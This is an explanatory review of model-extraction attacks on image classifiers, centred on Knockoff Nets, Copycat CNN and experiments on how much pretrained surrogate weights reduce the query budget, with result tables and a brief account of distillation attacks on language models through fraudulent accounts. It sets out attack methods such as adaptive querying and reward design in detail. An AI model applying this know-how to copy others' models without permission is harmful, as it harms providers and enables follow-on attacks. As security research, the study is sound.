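# Pretrained surrogates in model extraction: Knockoff Nets and its extension to language models

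## What is model extraction, and what does a pretrained surrogate change?

In model extraction, also called model stealing, an attacker copies a machine-learning model that they can use but cannot see inside. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records its outputs, and trains a second model to reproduce them. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on these attacks and defences against them, the earliest from 2005 and most from 2016 onwards.

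The builder of the second model can start from random parameters or download parameters that someone else has already trained on a large general dataset. Starting from the downloaded parameters usually means that the builder needs far fewer answers from the first model, though it isn't obvious how many fewer, or in which cases.

### The setting

Take a company that sells bird identification. It collects photographs, pays experts to label each one with a species, trains a neural network on them and puts the network on a server. Customers send a photograph through a programming interface (an API) and get a prediction back. They never see the network's parameters. This network is the victim model, and an attack on it runs in four steps:

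1. The attacker gathers inputs without labels, for instance photographs from a public dataset.
2. The attacker sends some number of them, B, to the victim. B is the query budget.
3. The attacker stores each input together with the victim's answer. These pairs form the transfer set, $\{(x_i, V(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{B}$, where $V(x)$ stands for the victim's answer to input $x$.
4. The attacker trains a model of their own, the surrogate, on the transfer set. The victim's answers go where an ordinary training run would have human labels.

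The query budget matters because providers charge for queries and may notice unusual numbers of them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) recorded Google's minimum price at the time as $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, 100,000 queries cost $50, so price alone may not stop an attacker. A provider that limits or monitors its customers' traffic could be a bigger obstacle.

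A threat model describes what the attacker knows and can do. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) sorts an attacker's capabilities into three categories: knowledge of the victim, access to data, and how the attacker chooses queries. An attacker may or may not know the victim's architecture. The available inputs might come from the victim's own training data, from the same general domain (dog photographs, for a model that identifies dog breeds), or from somewhere unrelated. Queries that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), the image-classifier attack that much later work builds on, assumes an attacker who doesn't know the architecture, the training data, or even what the output classes mean.

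### Why anyone would want a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, divide the motives into theft and reconnaissance.

People steal models to save or make money. Data, expert labels and the search for a good training recipe are all expensive, and the final training run may be the smaller part of the cost. One of the victim models Orekondy and colleagues used grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, a task whose labels are hard to get. Someone with a working copy avoids most of this expense and can stop paying per query or sell a competing service.

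Reconnaissance means using the copy to prepare another attack. The attacker can inspect the surrogate's parameters and run any number of trials on it without the provider seeing them. For example, the attacker can search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, in the hope that they will also fool the victim. The attacker can also use the surrogate for membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the victim's training data. Tramèr and colleagues add that a copy of a spam or malware filter lets the attacker practice evading the real one.

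### How extraction differs from distillation

Training one model on another's outputs is also a standard and legitimate technique. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher", so that the student could replace the teacher and take less compute to run. They also coined the phrase "transfer set".

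For classifiers, distillation and extraction differ in what the copier has access to. A developer distilling their own model can read the teacher's logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities) and usually has the original training data with its true labels. An extraction attacker has only what the interface returns. Orekondy and colleagues therefore treat distillation as a special case of extraction in which the copier already knows a great deal about the victim model.

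For language models that technical line has blurred, because people now use "distillation" for almost any training on a stronger model's text. The remaining distinction is whether the model's owner permits it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, but accuses three Chinese laboratories of extracting capabilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In a memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, OpenAI similarly accepts some distillation, but not the use of its outputs to build imitations of its frontier models.

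The security literature uses "extraction" and "stealing" as names for a technical procedure, whether or not it is theft in law. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that unauthorised distillation mostly isn't theft. The distiller never takes the weights, and ordinary outputs are poor candidates for trade secrets because anyone with an account can get them. On this view, the clearest legal wrong is using false identities and evading access controls.

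### What counts as a successful copy

Saying that a surrogate works can mean at least three things, and papers that report different ones are easy to misread.

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. It measures how well the surrogate performs the victim's task, regardless of whether it agrees with the victim. Authors often divide it by the victim's accuracy to get relative accuracy, so a surrogate at 88% against a victim at 90% scores 0.98×.

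Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which surrogate and victim give the same answer, right or wrong. Write $V(x)$ and $S(x)$ for the top class that the victim and the surrogate give to input $x$. Over $n$ test inputs,

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[S(x_i) = V(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two classes match and 0 if they don't. Replace $V(x_i)$ with the true label $y_i$ and the same formula gives the surrogate's accuracy. Some papers call fidelity "agreement", and Tramèr and colleagues, confusingly, call it "extraction accuracy".

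Functional equivalence is much stricter. It requires the surrogate's output to equal the victim's on every possible input, including inputs unlike any in a test set. The two models can still have different parameters. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in a common type of network, multiplying everything flowing into a neuron by a positive constant and dividing everything flowing out by the same constant leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

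Functional equivalence is easy to achieve for simple models. A logistic regression on $d$ input features has $d+1$ unknown parameters, and each probability it returns gives one linear equation in them, so $d+1$ random queries are normally enough to solve for the whole model. But Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer neural networks of width $3k$ need on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values each input feature can take. With 8-bit pixels ($p = 256$) and a width of 30, that is about $10^{24}$ queries. This is a worst case, and in the same paper they recover the weights of some small two-layer networks directly. Attackers who train a surrogate on a transfer set aim for accuracy or fidelity instead.

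Those two can come apart by a surprising amount. Take a victim that is right on 90 of 100 test images and a surrogate that is right on 88. Their fidelity depends on whether they go wrong on the same images, and in the same way:

| Out of 100 test images | Least overlap in errors | Most overlap in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 78 | 88 |
| Only the victim right | 12 | 2 |
| Only the surrogate right | 10 | 0 |
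| Both wrong, with the same wrong class | 0 | 10 |
| **Fidelity** | **78%** | **98%** |

In the left-hand column, the surrogate gets right every image that the victim gets wrong and makes its 12 errors on other images. In the right-hand column, it repeats all 10 of the victim's errors and adds 2 of its own. The relative accuracy is 0.98× in both cases. A high relative accuracy is therefore evidence that the surrogate can do the task, but little evidence that it behaves like the victim on the images the victim gets wrong.

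In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) used 45,000 queries and a pretrained surrogate to attack an image classifier that was 93.61% accurate. The surrogate was more accurate than the victim, at 96.67%, and its fidelity was 93.50%. Given only the two accuracies, the fidelity could have been anywhere from about 90.3% to 96.9%.

Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on the attacker's motive. An attacker who wants to run a rival service cares about accuracy and would prefer a copy without the victim's mistakes. Someone looking for inputs that fool the victim needs fidelity, because the copy has to share those mistakes.

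### Soft and hard labels

Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of information that the victim's answer can contain, from least to most: the top class alone, the top class with its score, the top few classes with scores, all classes with scores, and the raw logits. Most of the literature compares hard labels, which give only the top class, with soft labels, which give the probability of every class.

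A classifier with three classes (sparrow, finch and heron) might give one photograph probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. The hard label is the most probable class, "sparrow". The soft label is the full set of probabilities, which also shows that the bird looks a good deal like a finch and hardly at all like a heron. If a second photograph gets 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, its hard label is also "sparrow", so only the soft labels distinguish the two photographs.

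This affects training directly. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy,

$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability in the label for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the surrogate's. Suppose that one surrogate gives the first photograph 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, exactly like the victim, and that another gives it 0.70, 0.02 and 0.28, mistaking the finch-like bird for a heron-like one. Under the hard label both have a loss of 0.36 (with natural logarithms), because only the sparrow term counts. Under the soft label the losses are 0.68 and 1.37, and training pushes the confused surrogate towards the victim's view of the bird.

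Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using a large network's softened probabilities, leaving every image of a 3 out of the transfer set. After they adjusted a single parameter, the small network's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. Softening helps because it flattens these probabilities so that the small ones count for more. An attacker learns much less from a victim model that returns 0.999 for its top class, unless the attacker applies the same softening afterwards.

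In a 2025 review of 44 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found that surrogates trained on the target model's probabilities were better than those trained on its labels alone in every paper that compared the two.

### Starting from pretrained weights

A neural network for classification has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is the stack of layers that turns an input into features, a list of numbers summarising the image or sentence. The head is the small final layer that turns those features into an answer. In ResNet-34, a standard image network with about 21 million parameters, a head that classifies 200 bird species has only about 100,000 of them.

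With random initialisation, also called training from scratch, the backbone and head both start with random weights, and the model must learn everything from the training data. With pretraining, most of this learning happens beforehand on a large general dataset. For image models, that is often ImageNet, a public collection whose most used subset has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For language models, it is a large body of text. The developers of many such models publish the resulting weights, so anyone can take the backbone, replace the head with one that fits a new task, and continue training on a smaller dataset. This further training, called fine-tuning, can update every layer or freeze the backbone and change only the head.

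An attacker builds a pretrained surrogate the way people usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, which here is the transfer set. The attacker downloads a public backbone, attaches a head with one output for each of the victim's classes, and fine-tunes on the victim's answers. Pretraining uses none of the query budget because someone else has already done it.

The proportion of queries that pretraining saves depends on the accuracy at which surrogates are compared, even within one experiment. In *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, Ahamed, Roy and colleagues (2025) copied a victim model with 82.39% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their surrogate trained from scratch needed 20,000 queries to reach 66.0% accuracy, while a pretrained one reached 66.9% with 5,000, roughly a fourfold reduction.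 At a slightly higher accuracy, the surrogate trained from scratch needed 25,000 queries to reach 68.9%, while the pretrained one reached 69.7% with 10,000, a reduction of about two and a half times.

The central question is how many queries an attacker saves by starting from a pretrained model, and under what conditions. That number could depend on how close the pretraining data are to the victim's task, whether the queries are in-distribution, whether the victim returns soft or hard labels, and whether the attacker wants accuracy or fidelity. The provider probably started from a pretrained model too. If the victim and surrogate were both built from the same public weights, some of the attacker's apparent success may come from this shared ancestry rather than from pretraining itself.

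## How does the Knockoff Nets attack work?

### Copycat CNN

Six months before Orekondy and colleagues posted Knockoff Nets in December 2018, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, tried to copy image classifiers using photographs unrelated to the classifiers' tasks. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, was then the standard network for images.) One victim recognised seven facial expressions, another sorted small photographs into nine kinds of object, and the third detected crosswalks in satellite images. Their queries were about 3.4 million general photographs from two public collections, ImageNet and Microsoft COCO. They discarded the photographs' own labels and kept only the victim's top class for each one, so this was a hard-label attack.

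The surrogates scored nearly as high as their victims, with 83.0% against 88.7% on facial expressions (0.94×), 94.0% against 95.3% on objects (0.99×), and 95.0% against 95.8% on crosswalks (0.99×). For each task, Correia-Silva and colleagues also trained two networks on a smaller set of images from the task's own domain, one with the correct labels and one with the victim's. The network trained on the victim's labels did better on all three tasks, and by almost eight points on objects (90.0% against 82.1%).

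Their method starts the surrogate from pretrained weights, ideally ones trained on a task close to the victim's, and otherwise general ImageNet weights. They used a face-recognition network for facial expressions and ImageNet weights for the other two tasks. But in all three experiments, they built the victim from the same starting weights and with the same architecture (VGG-16, an older standard image network) as the surrogate.

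Knockoff Nets also copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API. Getting labels for the 3.4 million general photographs cost $342 and took almost four days. The resulting surrogate scored 34.1% on a test set of faces where the API scored 35.1%. A second surrogate, trained on about 66,000 face images that cost $6.57 to label, scored 35.4%. These results are impressive relative to the API's, but the API's score was easier to match because it was low (guessing among seven expressions gets about 14%).

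### What the attacker knows

Knockoff Nets took on harder tasks than Copycat CNN, with up to 256 classes, and its main experiments used 60,000 queries, less than a fiftieth as many. The attack is still a common point of comparison. For example, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two extraction attacks.

The victim accepts any image and returns a soft label with $K$ probabilities. The attacker can therefore count the outputs, but can't tell whether output 37 is a species of sparrow or a type of room. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, training data or training settings either.

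Orekondy and colleagues measure the surrogate's accuracy, not its fidelity, on the victim's own test images, which the attacker never sees. Earlier attacks assumed more knowledge, such as the type of model or part of the training data. When Orekondy and colleagues tried Tramèr and colleagues' method on the Knockoff Nets victim models, it did no better than guessing.

### Random querying

The simplest version of the attack picks its query images at random from a large public collection. This wastes queries, since a bird classifier, for example, may receive thousands of photographs of dogs.

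Those dog photographs are still useful. The victim has to divide its probability among its $K$ classes for any image, and how it does so gives information about which visual features raise which output. One victim in the paper recognises 256 kinds of object, including the cartoon character Homer Simpson. It gave some unrelated ImageNet pictures a high probability of being Homer Simpson, in one case 0.81. A surrogate trained on such answers, without any pictures of the character, recognised 92% of the Homer Simpson images in the test set.

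### Training the surrogate

The attacker picks a reasonably large standard network, loads weights pretrained on ImageNet, and trains it on the transfer set. The loss is the soft-label cross-entropy defined earlier, averaged over the $B$ queries.

Take again the sparrow photograph to which a victim gives 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 for sparrow, finch and heron. If the surrogate gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the loss on this image is

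$$-(0.70\ln 0.50 + 0.28\ln 0.30 + 0.02\ln 0.20) \approx 0.85$$

A perfect copy would still have a loss of 0.68, because that much comes from the victim's own uncertainty. Training can remove only the other 0.17, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Orekondy and colleagues point out that minimising the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence.

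### Adaptive querying

The second version of the attack uses the victim's earlier answers to decide which images to send next. It needs a label for each image in the attacker's collection, such as one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. These labels don't have to match the victim's classes, and Orekondy and colleagues suggest that automatic clustering could supply them.

The attacker arranges the labels in a tree. For ImageNet, the tree has a single root, 30 broad groups below it, and the 1,000 categories as leaves. The attack then repeats a loop:

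1. Start at the root and choose a branch at random at each level, using the current probabilities, until reaching a category such as "goldfinch".
2. Send a few images from that category to the victim (four at a time in the experiments).
3. Compute a reward from the answers, and train the surrogate on them.
4. Make the chosen branches more likely if the reward was above its recent average, and less likely if it was below.

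This is a form of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each branch $z$ has a score $H(z)$, and the attack chooses among neighbouring branches with probability

$$\pi(z) = \frac{e^{H(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H(z')}}$$

After a reward $r$, with a recent average of $\bar r$ and a learning rate of $\alpha$, the scores of the chosen branch $z$ and of each neighbour $z'$ change as follows:

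$$H(z) \leftarrow H(z) + \alpha(r-\bar r)(1-\pi(z)), \qquad H(z') \leftarrow H(z') - \alpha(r-\bar r)\,\pi(z')$$

Suppose that there are two branches, birds and vehicles, with scores of 0 and so a probability of 0.5 each. The attack picks birds and gets a reward of 0.8 when the recent average is 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the score for birds rises to 0.05 and the score for vehicles falls to −0.05, which makes the next choice of birds 52.5% likely. (The published paper has a plus sign in the second update. With two branches, that would raise both scores equally and the attack would learn nothing, so it's presumably a misprint for the minus sign of the standard algorithm.)

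The reward can combine three quantities. The certainty reward is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities:

$$R^{\text{cert}} = p_{k_1} - p_{k_2}$$

A large gap suggests that the image resembles the victim's training data. The diversity reward adds up how far each class's probability exceeds its recent average, which discourages the attack from querying one class repeatedly. The loss reward is the surrogate's cross-entropy on the image, and it favours images on which the surrogate's predictions still differ from the victim's.

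Here are the three rewards for some invented answers from the three-class bird model, if its recent answers average 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10:

| Image | Victim's answer | Surrogate's answer | Certainty | Diversity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Heron | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Truck | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

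The heron scores well on all three rewards. The surrogate already gives almost the same answer as the victim for the truck, but the truck still gets the highest loss reward because cross-entropy includes the victim's uncertainty. The certainty reward counteracts this. When the attack uses several rewards, it rescales each to between 0 and 1 and adds them, so that none dominates.

Rewarding certainty is the reverse of common practice in active learning, where a developer chooses which images to have people label and often prefers the ones the model is unsure about. In active learning, every image in the collection usually belongs to the task, but in Knockoff Nets most don't, and the victim model is often uncertain because an image is unrelated to its task. Orekondy and colleagues tried rewarding uncertainty, and it worked poorly.

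### The experiments

The four victims are all ResNet-34 networks that Orekondy and colleagues fine-tuned from ImageNet weights:

| Victim | Task | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 kinds of object | 23,300 | 78.8% |
| CUBS200 | 200 bird species | 6,000 | 76.5% |
| Indoor67 | 67 types of indoor scene | 14,300 | 74.9% |
| Diabetic5 | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 34,100 | 58.1% |

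Orekondy and colleagues drew queries from four sources. The first is the victim's own training images, used as a reference point. The second is ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images, and the third is about 550,000 images from OpenImages, a public collection of Flickr photographs. They call these two the open world, where any overlap with the victim's classes is accidental. The fourth is a pool of 2.2 million images that combines these two sources with the training data of all four victims. They call this the closed world because it includes the victim's training images.

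That overlap varies a lot. ImageNet has categories matching 42% of the Caltech256 classes and 15% of the indoor scenes, but only 2 of the 200 bird species and none of the eye-disease grades. The figures for OpenImages are 44%, 6%, one species and none. Orekondy and colleagues describe these counts as something of a lower bound. For example, they don't count ImageNet's general "hummingbird" category as a match for the three hummingbird species in CUBS200.

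### How accurate the copies were

This table gives each surrogate's accuracy, with its relative accuracy in brackets. Surrogates in the last six rows had a budget of 60,000 queries.

| Source of queries | CUBS200 | Caltech256 | Diabetic5 | Indoor67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's training images | 70.3% (0.92×) | 82.6% (1.05×) | 54.3% (0.93×) | 74.4% (0.99×) |
| Closed world, random | 68.3% (0.89×) | 76.6% (0.97×) | 48.9% (0.84×) | 68.3% (0.91×) |
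| Closed world, adaptive | 74.7% (0.98×) | 82.7% (1.05×) | 48.3% (0.83×) | 76.3% (1.02×) |
| ImageNet, random | 68.0% (0.89×) | 75.4% (0.96×) | 47.7% (0.82×) | 66.5% (0.89×) |
| ImageNet, adaptive | 69.7% (0.91×) | 76.2% (0.97×) | 44.6% (0.77×) | 69.9% (0.93×) |
| OpenImages, random | 65.6% (0.86×) | 73.6% (0.93×) | 47.0% (0.81×) | 69.9% (0.93×) |
| OpenImages, adaptive | 70.1% (0.92×) | 74.2% (0.94×) | 47.7% (0.82×) | 70.2% (0.94×) |

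The random open-world rows are the most surprising. An attacker who knows nothing about the task and sends ordinary photographs in no particular order gets a surrogate with 0.81× to 0.96× the victim's accuracy. On the bird task, the surrogate reaches 68.0% accuracy even though more than 90% of the species never appear in the queries. Some later attacks generate artificial queries instead of using public photographs, but they need millions of queries while Knockoff Nets needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023).

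Relative accuracy makes the Diabetic5 result look better than it is. The test set has equal numbers of images from five grades, so random guessing is 20% accurate, which is already 0.34× the victim's accuracy. The surrogate trained on random ImageNet queries achieves about 0.73 of the victim's improvement over guessing. Correcting for guessing makes almost no difference on the bird task, where guessing is only 0.5% accurate.

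Each relevant query still helps the surrogate much more than an irrelevant one. The surrogate reaches 70.3% accuracy with the victim's roughly 6,000 bird photographs, slightly higher than with 60,000 random images from ImageNet.

This also helps explain the paper's best-known result about adaptive querying. In the closed world, random querying needs 60,000 queries to reach 68.3% on the bird task, while adaptive querying needs only 10,000. The victim's bird photographs make up less than 0.3% of the pool, so 60,000 random draws would include only about 160 of them. Orekondy and colleagues found that adaptive querying first drew on the victim's own bird dataset and, after using that up, turned to related images such as ostriches and jaguars.

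A real attacker's collection is unlikely to contain the victim's training set, so the sixfold saving is probably close to a best case. But the saving doesn't depend on having the whole training set. In a further test on Caltech256, Orekondy and colleagues left only a tenth of the overlapping images in the pool, and adaptive querying lost at most 3% in performance. Without the tree of labels, the attack needed twice as many queries to reach 50% on the bird task.

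In the open world the gains are smaller. The clearest reduction in queries is on the bird task with OpenImages, where adaptive querying reaches 57% accuracy with two-thirds of the queries. Orekondy and colleagues write that adaptive querying improves accuracy consistently for all the victims, but their results don't fully support this. On Diabetic5 it does worse than random querying with two of the three sources, by about three points with ImageNet. They attribute the poor result on this victim to its confidence. It gives confident answers to all images, so the certainty reward doesn't separate useful queries from useless ones.

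Adaptive querying can also help an attacker work out what an unfamiliar victim model does. With ImageNet as the source and the bird classifier as the victim, it increasingly selected images from the goldfinch, house finch, junco and indigo bunting categories.

### When the victim returns less information

A provider could try to frustrate the attack by returning less than the full soft label. Orekondy and colleagues tested this on Caltech256 with ImageNet queries, and compared each surrogate with one trained on the full probabilities:

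| What the victim returns | Accuracy relative to a surrogate trained on full soft labels |
|---|---|
| Top class only (hard label) | 0.76–0.84×, depending on the budget |
| Top 2 probabilities | 0.91× |
| Top 5 probabilities | 0.96× |
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 0.99× |

Rounding therefore barely weakens the attack. Returning only the top class weakens it much more, but this removes confidence scores that honest customers may want, and the attack still works. Copycat CNN had shown that hard labels can be enough for a close copy, though with millions of queries and at most nine classes.

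### The surrogate's architecture

In the experiments above, the victim and surrogate were both ResNet-34. To test whether the attacker needs to guess the victim's architecture, Orekondy and colleagues attacked two Caltech256 victims, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, with seven surrogate architectures. These ranged from AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, to the larger ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161.

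Whether the surrogate shared the victim's architecture mattered little. ResNet-34 copied the VGG-16 victim about as well as VGG-16 did, and the reverse was also true. More powerful surrogates did better, with AlexNet performing worst and the largest networks best. An attacker can therefore download the best network available without identifying the victim's architecture. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that when Atli and colleagues replicated the attack, different architectures again worked well if both models were pretrained.

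### A commercial service

Orekondy and colleagues also attacked a commercial interface that takes a photograph and returns attributes of each face in it, with probabilities. Such services charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries at the time. An image without a face would have returned nothing, so they drew their queries at random from two sets of faces: CelebA, which has 220,000 images of celebrities, and 98,000 faces cropped from OpenImages.

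The Knockoff Nets attack cost about $30 and produced surrogates with 0.76× to 0.82× of the service's accuracy. Surrogates trained on the more varied OpenImages faces reached 0.82× on both test sets, and ResNet-101 did no better than the smaller ResNet-34.

This attacker had some advantages over the one in the main experiments, since they knew what the outputs meant and had plenty of images of the right kind. The test labels are also less independent than usual, because Orekondy and colleagues couldn't get the provider's test data and instead used the service's own annotations for about 5,000 images, which they screened by hand. The score may therefore reflect agreement with the service as well as accuracy. On the other hand, this is the only victim in the paper that Orekondy and colleagues didn't build themselves, and they didn't choose its starting weights.

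### Two roles for ImageNet

ImageNet enters the main experiments in two ways, and both could make the attack look stronger than it would otherwise be.

The attacker can query the victim with ImageNet photographs. The surrogate's backbone has already trained on these, so they might be unusually good material for teaching it a new task. The OpenImages experiments test this by using queries from a different collection. With random querying, switching from ImageNet to OpenImages lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on Caltech256, 2.4 on the bird task and 0.7 on Diabetic5, and raises it by 3.4 on the indoor scenes, for an average loss of about 0.4 points. With adaptive querying, OpenImages gives slightly higher accuracy on average. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the OpenImages collection is less than half the size and overlaps differently with the victims' classes, but it's good evidence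 that the attack doesn't depend on reusing the pretraining images as queries.

Two collections of everyday photographs are not enough to establish Orekondy and colleagues' broader conclusion that any large, diverse set of images makes a good transfer set.

ImageNet also provided the starting weights for every victim and surrogate in the main experiments, including the surrogates trained on OpenImages queries. Comparing query sources therefore can't show how much of the attack's success comes from this shared start. Comparing architectures can't show it either, because the VGG-16 and ResNet-34 models, though they can't have the same weights, were pretrained on the same images. Orekondy and colleagues varied the starting weights only in a supplementary experiment, with smaller victims that they had trained from scratch.

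## How many queries does a pretrained start save on image tasks?

To measure how much a pretrained start helps, a researcher has to train two surrogates that differ only in their starting weights, and few have done so. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that 29 don't state which weights the surrogate started from. Of the other 18, nine used random weights, seven used pretrained ones, and two tried both.

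Such experiments usually report the difference in accuracy at a given budget. That isn't the same as the number of queries saved, because accuracy rises quickly over the first few thousand queries and slowly after that. To count queries, fix an accuracy $a$ and compare the budgets that the two surrogates need to reach it:

$$\text{saving}(a) = \frac{B_{\text{random}}(a)}{B_{\text{pretrained}}(a)}$$

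A saving of 3 means that the surrogate trained from scratch needs three times as many queries as the pretrained one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, also recommends comparing query counts at a fixed fidelity, because final accuracy can hide whether a technique saves ten queries or millions.

### Victims without pretrained weights

Orekondy and colleagues made this comparison in the supplement to Knockoff Nets. They trained a small victim from random weights on each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10's. Each surrogate had its victim's architecture. Some surrogates started from random weights, and others had first learned to classify the attacker's query images using their original labels.

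After 50,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 victim, the surrogate reached 78.9% accuracy with this pretraining, compared with 46.5% without it. Shared starting weights can't explain the 32-point gain, because the victim and surrogate had none.

The supplement is inconsistent about where those 50,000 queries came from. According to the text, they came from the victim's own data, which would mean CIFAR-10. But the results plot shows only two query sources for this victim, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (100,000 ImageNet pictures in 200 categories), so the text probably has the wrong symbol. The low accuracy also suggests an error. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained a small network from random weights to about 90% with 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, so 46.5% would be strangely low for 50,000. The 32-point gain therefore most likely came from out-of-distribution queries.

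If the source was CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, both surrogates were trained on the same photographs, and pretraining only added a second set of labels. An attacker who downloads a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs gets much stronger pretraining, so ImageNet weights might have helped even more.

### ImageNet weights against random ones

In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) wanted to know how well an attacker would do against companies that train models on private data in fields with no suitable public weights. They repeated the random-query version of Knockoff Nets but started the surrogate from random weights instead of ImageNet weights. The victims returned soft labels.

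| Victim and its accuracy | Queries | Surrogate | Starting weights | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256, ResNet-34, 78.4% | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 78.1% |
| | | ResNet-34 | Random | 20.1% |
| | | ResNet-50 | Random | 21.1% |
| | | ResNet-18 | Random | 21.8% |
| Caltech256, ResNet-50, 85.2% | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | ResNet-18 | Random | 22.4% |
| | 100,000 from ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Random | 29.7% |
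| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 84.5% | 100,000 from ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Random | 23.6% |
| | | ResNet-50 | Random | 18.1% |
| | 1,000,000 from ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Random | 77.8% |

The first two surrogates differ only in their starting weights, and relative accuracy falls from 1.00× to 0.26× between them. Neither a more accurate victim nor a different architecture helped much.

It's hard to calculate a query saving from this, because none of the random surrogates came close to 78% on Caltech-256. The dataset has only about 23,000 training images, so an attacker who wants to make many more queries needs images from another source. With 100,000 ImageNet photographs, a surrogate trained from random weights reached only 29.7%. In the main Knockoff Nets experiments, a pretrained surrogate reached 75.4% on the same task with 60,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The two experiments used different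 victim and surrogate architectures, but that is unlikely to explain the 46-point gap. Nobody has shown how many queries of this kind a random start would need to reach 75%, or whether any number would be enough.

A randomly initialized surrogate can work if the query budget is large enough. Against the ImageNet victim, increasing the budget from 100,000 to 1,000,000 queries raised the ResNet-50 surrogate from 18.1% to 77.8%, but a million queries is most of the victim's own training set.

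The Caltech-256 comparison is probably close to a best case for pretraining. Ten thousand images across 256 classes is about 39 per class, which is very little for training a large network from scratch, wherever the labels come from. ImageNet also has categories matching 42% of the Caltech-256 classes, and Oliynyk and colleagues object that the pretraining data overlapped with the victim's. The victim started from ImageNet weights too. Atli and colleagues found that a pretrained surrogate does worse against a victim without a pretrained start, so some of the 58 points could come from both models having started from ImageNet weights.

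Zhang and colleagues also found that without pretraining, a larger surrogate isn't reliably better. Against the ImageNet victim, ResNet-18 beat the larger ResNet-50 by more than five points at 100,000 queries. In Knockoff Nets, where every surrogate in the architecture comparison had pretrained weights, larger networks were generally better copies. Comparing the same large architecture with and without pretraining may therefore overstate how many queries pretraining saves, since an attacker without pretrained weights could choose a smaller network.

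### Counting the queries saved

The fourfold and two-and-a-half-fold savings mentioned earlier are rough figures for one of the victims that Ahamed and colleagues attacked, and their full results allow a closer estimate. They were studying federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the updated parameters to a server, which averages them. They attacked three victims for each task. One had ordinary centralised training, and the other two had federated training with five and ten participants. All the surrogates had ordinary training.

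The victim was trained on half of each training set, and the queries came from the other half, so they were in-distribution. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 25,000 queries therefore had as many images as the victim's owner.

The table gives each surrogate's accuracy, averaged over the three victims. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. The ResNet surrogates copied ResNet victims, and the basic CNN, a simpler network, copied basic CNN victims.

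| Task | Surrogate and start | 5,000 queries | 10,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, random | 52.4% | 58.9% | 65.7% | 68.6% |
| | ResNet, pretrained | 66.0% | 70.3% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| | Basic CNN, random | 56.5% | 63.7% | 70.5% | 72.9% |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet, random | 85.0% | 87.1% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| | ResNet, pretrained | 88.0% | 88.8% | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| | Basic CNN, random | 87.9% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

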